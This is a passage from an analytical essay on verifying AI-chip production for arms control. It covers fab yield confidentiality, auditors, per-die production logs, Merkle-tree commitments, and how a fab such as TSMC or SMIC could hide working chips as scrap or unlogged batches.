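If the fab reported only that it had made between 300,000 and 350,000 chips, an inspector who knew the wafer starts could put the yield between 50% and 58%. But the fab could make 348,000 chips, ship 330,000 to declared customers and hide the other 18,000, because both totals fall within the range. A wider range would protect the yield better but let the fab hide more chips. Repeated reports would also weaken the protection. If output varied widely from month to month, the rounding errors in twelve monthly reports would partly cancel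 out, and an inspector could estimate the year's average yield to within about 1.5 percentage points.

Releasing the totals a year late would help protect the fab's current yield. Yields usually improve as a process matures, so last year's figure would be less useful to a customer negotiating a price today. But hidden chips could run for a year before the totals exposed them. The fab could at least hand over its figures immediately in sealed form, so that it couldn't adjust them after learning what inspectors had found elsewhere.

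### An auditor who reports only a match

An auditor could compare the wafer starts, scrap records and shipments, and tell the governments only whether they matched. This would hide the yield from everyone except the auditor, whom both sides would have to trust.

The parties would have to agree on what counts as a match, because even honest records contain mistakes. A tolerance of 1% would let 3,300 of the 330,000 chips go missing every month without being flagged. The parties should also fix the auditor's questions in advance. Otherwise, a government could repeatedly ask whether the yield was above a number of its choice, and seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to determine the yield to within one percentage point.

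An auditor who compared only paperwork would miss the 18,000 working dies in the scrap, because false test results would agree with false scrap records. If 18,000 of the 270,000 rejects worked, testing 44 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a careful cheat would replace the working dies with dead ones, so the auditor would need to match each reject to its place on a particular wafer, which takes a detailed log.

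### What a production log holds

Cankaya argues that TSMC almost certainly has a record of every AI chip it has made. This is inferred from industry practice, not from TSMC's own documents, but the inference is reasonable because fabs need such records to trace faults. The fab burns an identifier into each chip during the wafer test, before packaging.

Other records can add to this. Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* describes a proposed system of digital certificates that would follow a chip from the fab to the finished computer. The wafer's certificate would include its lot, the manufacturing process and the test results. The packaged chip's certificate would include the chip's test data, a link to the wafer and the yield. A fab would presumably want to remove the yield before an inspector saw the certificate. An existing industry standard, SEMI E142, covers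 where each die sat on the wafer and where it went in the package. That would help trace the two compute dies in an Ascend 950, although packaging companies have been slow to adopt the standard.

Failed dies may have no identifier in these records. Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, says in the same article that there is no point in assigning one to a bad device. That makes commercial sense, but under an arms control agreement the supposedly bad dies are the ones most worth tracing. An agreement could require the fab to give every die an identifier before testing it. Some dies would be too badly damaged to hold or report one, so inspectors would still need the film for those.

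### Locking the log and opening parts of it

Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash that would expose any later change to its records. The fab would compute this hash with a Merkle tree. It would hash each entry, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. It would publish this final hash, called the root, for each batch of chips without revealing the batch's size.

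The fab can then reveal one entry without revealing the others. For a log of 600,000 dies, it would hand over the entry and about 20 hashes, which the inspector would use to recompute the root. The number of hashes reveals the size of the log to within a factor of two, so the fab should pad the log with dummy entries. It should also add a long random number to every entry before hashing it. Otherwise an inspector could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry by trying the limited number of possible wafers, positions and test results.

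Opening random log entries can also reveal the yield. If each entry shows whether the die passed, 100 entries would reveal the yield to within about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about three. Cankaya suggests showing entries only to inspectors with clearance, if they need to see them at all. A cleared auditor could draw 50 entries from the passes and 50 from the scrap, examine those dies, and report only whether each matched its entry. Because the number drawn from each group would be fixed, the report would not reveal the proportion of passes.

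This is probably the best of these methods for catching working dies recorded as scrap. The fab would have to produce whichever reject the auditor chose, and couldn't rewrite the log after learning the choice. It would have to keep its scrap for a while. The auditor would also need a trustworthy way to test dies, since a dishonest fab could program its own tester to fail good ones.

### Why a genuine log can still be incomplete

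Inspectors can't use the root to detect a batch of wafers that the fab never entered in the log. Every entry they open could be true while another 100,000 unlogged chips sit in a warehouse.

Cankaya calls this objection somewhat contrived. That seems fair for TSMC's past production, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and without any whistleblower coming forward. This is also why Cankaya wants the commitment made soon, before a dispute gives anyone a motive to falsify the record.

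The objection is much stronger for SMIC under a treaty, because the company's log would begin, or at least begin to matter, just when the Chinese government had a reason to leave some chips out.

An inspector who found an unlisted chip could prove that the log was incomplete by asking the fab to open the matching entry. But the chips that matter most would be in a hidden data centre, where no inspector could read them. To look for omissions without waiting to find an unlisted chip, inspectors would have to compare the log with evidence that SMIC doesn't produce, such as portal monitoring at the fab's exits or suppliers' records of how many blank wafers they sold it.

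Even counting the blank wafers wouldn't be enough, because fabs use some of them to check that machines are working properly, and those never become chips. A state could record an undeclared batch as test wafers, much as it could record working dies as scrap, so an auditor would have to ask to see some of the test wafers too.
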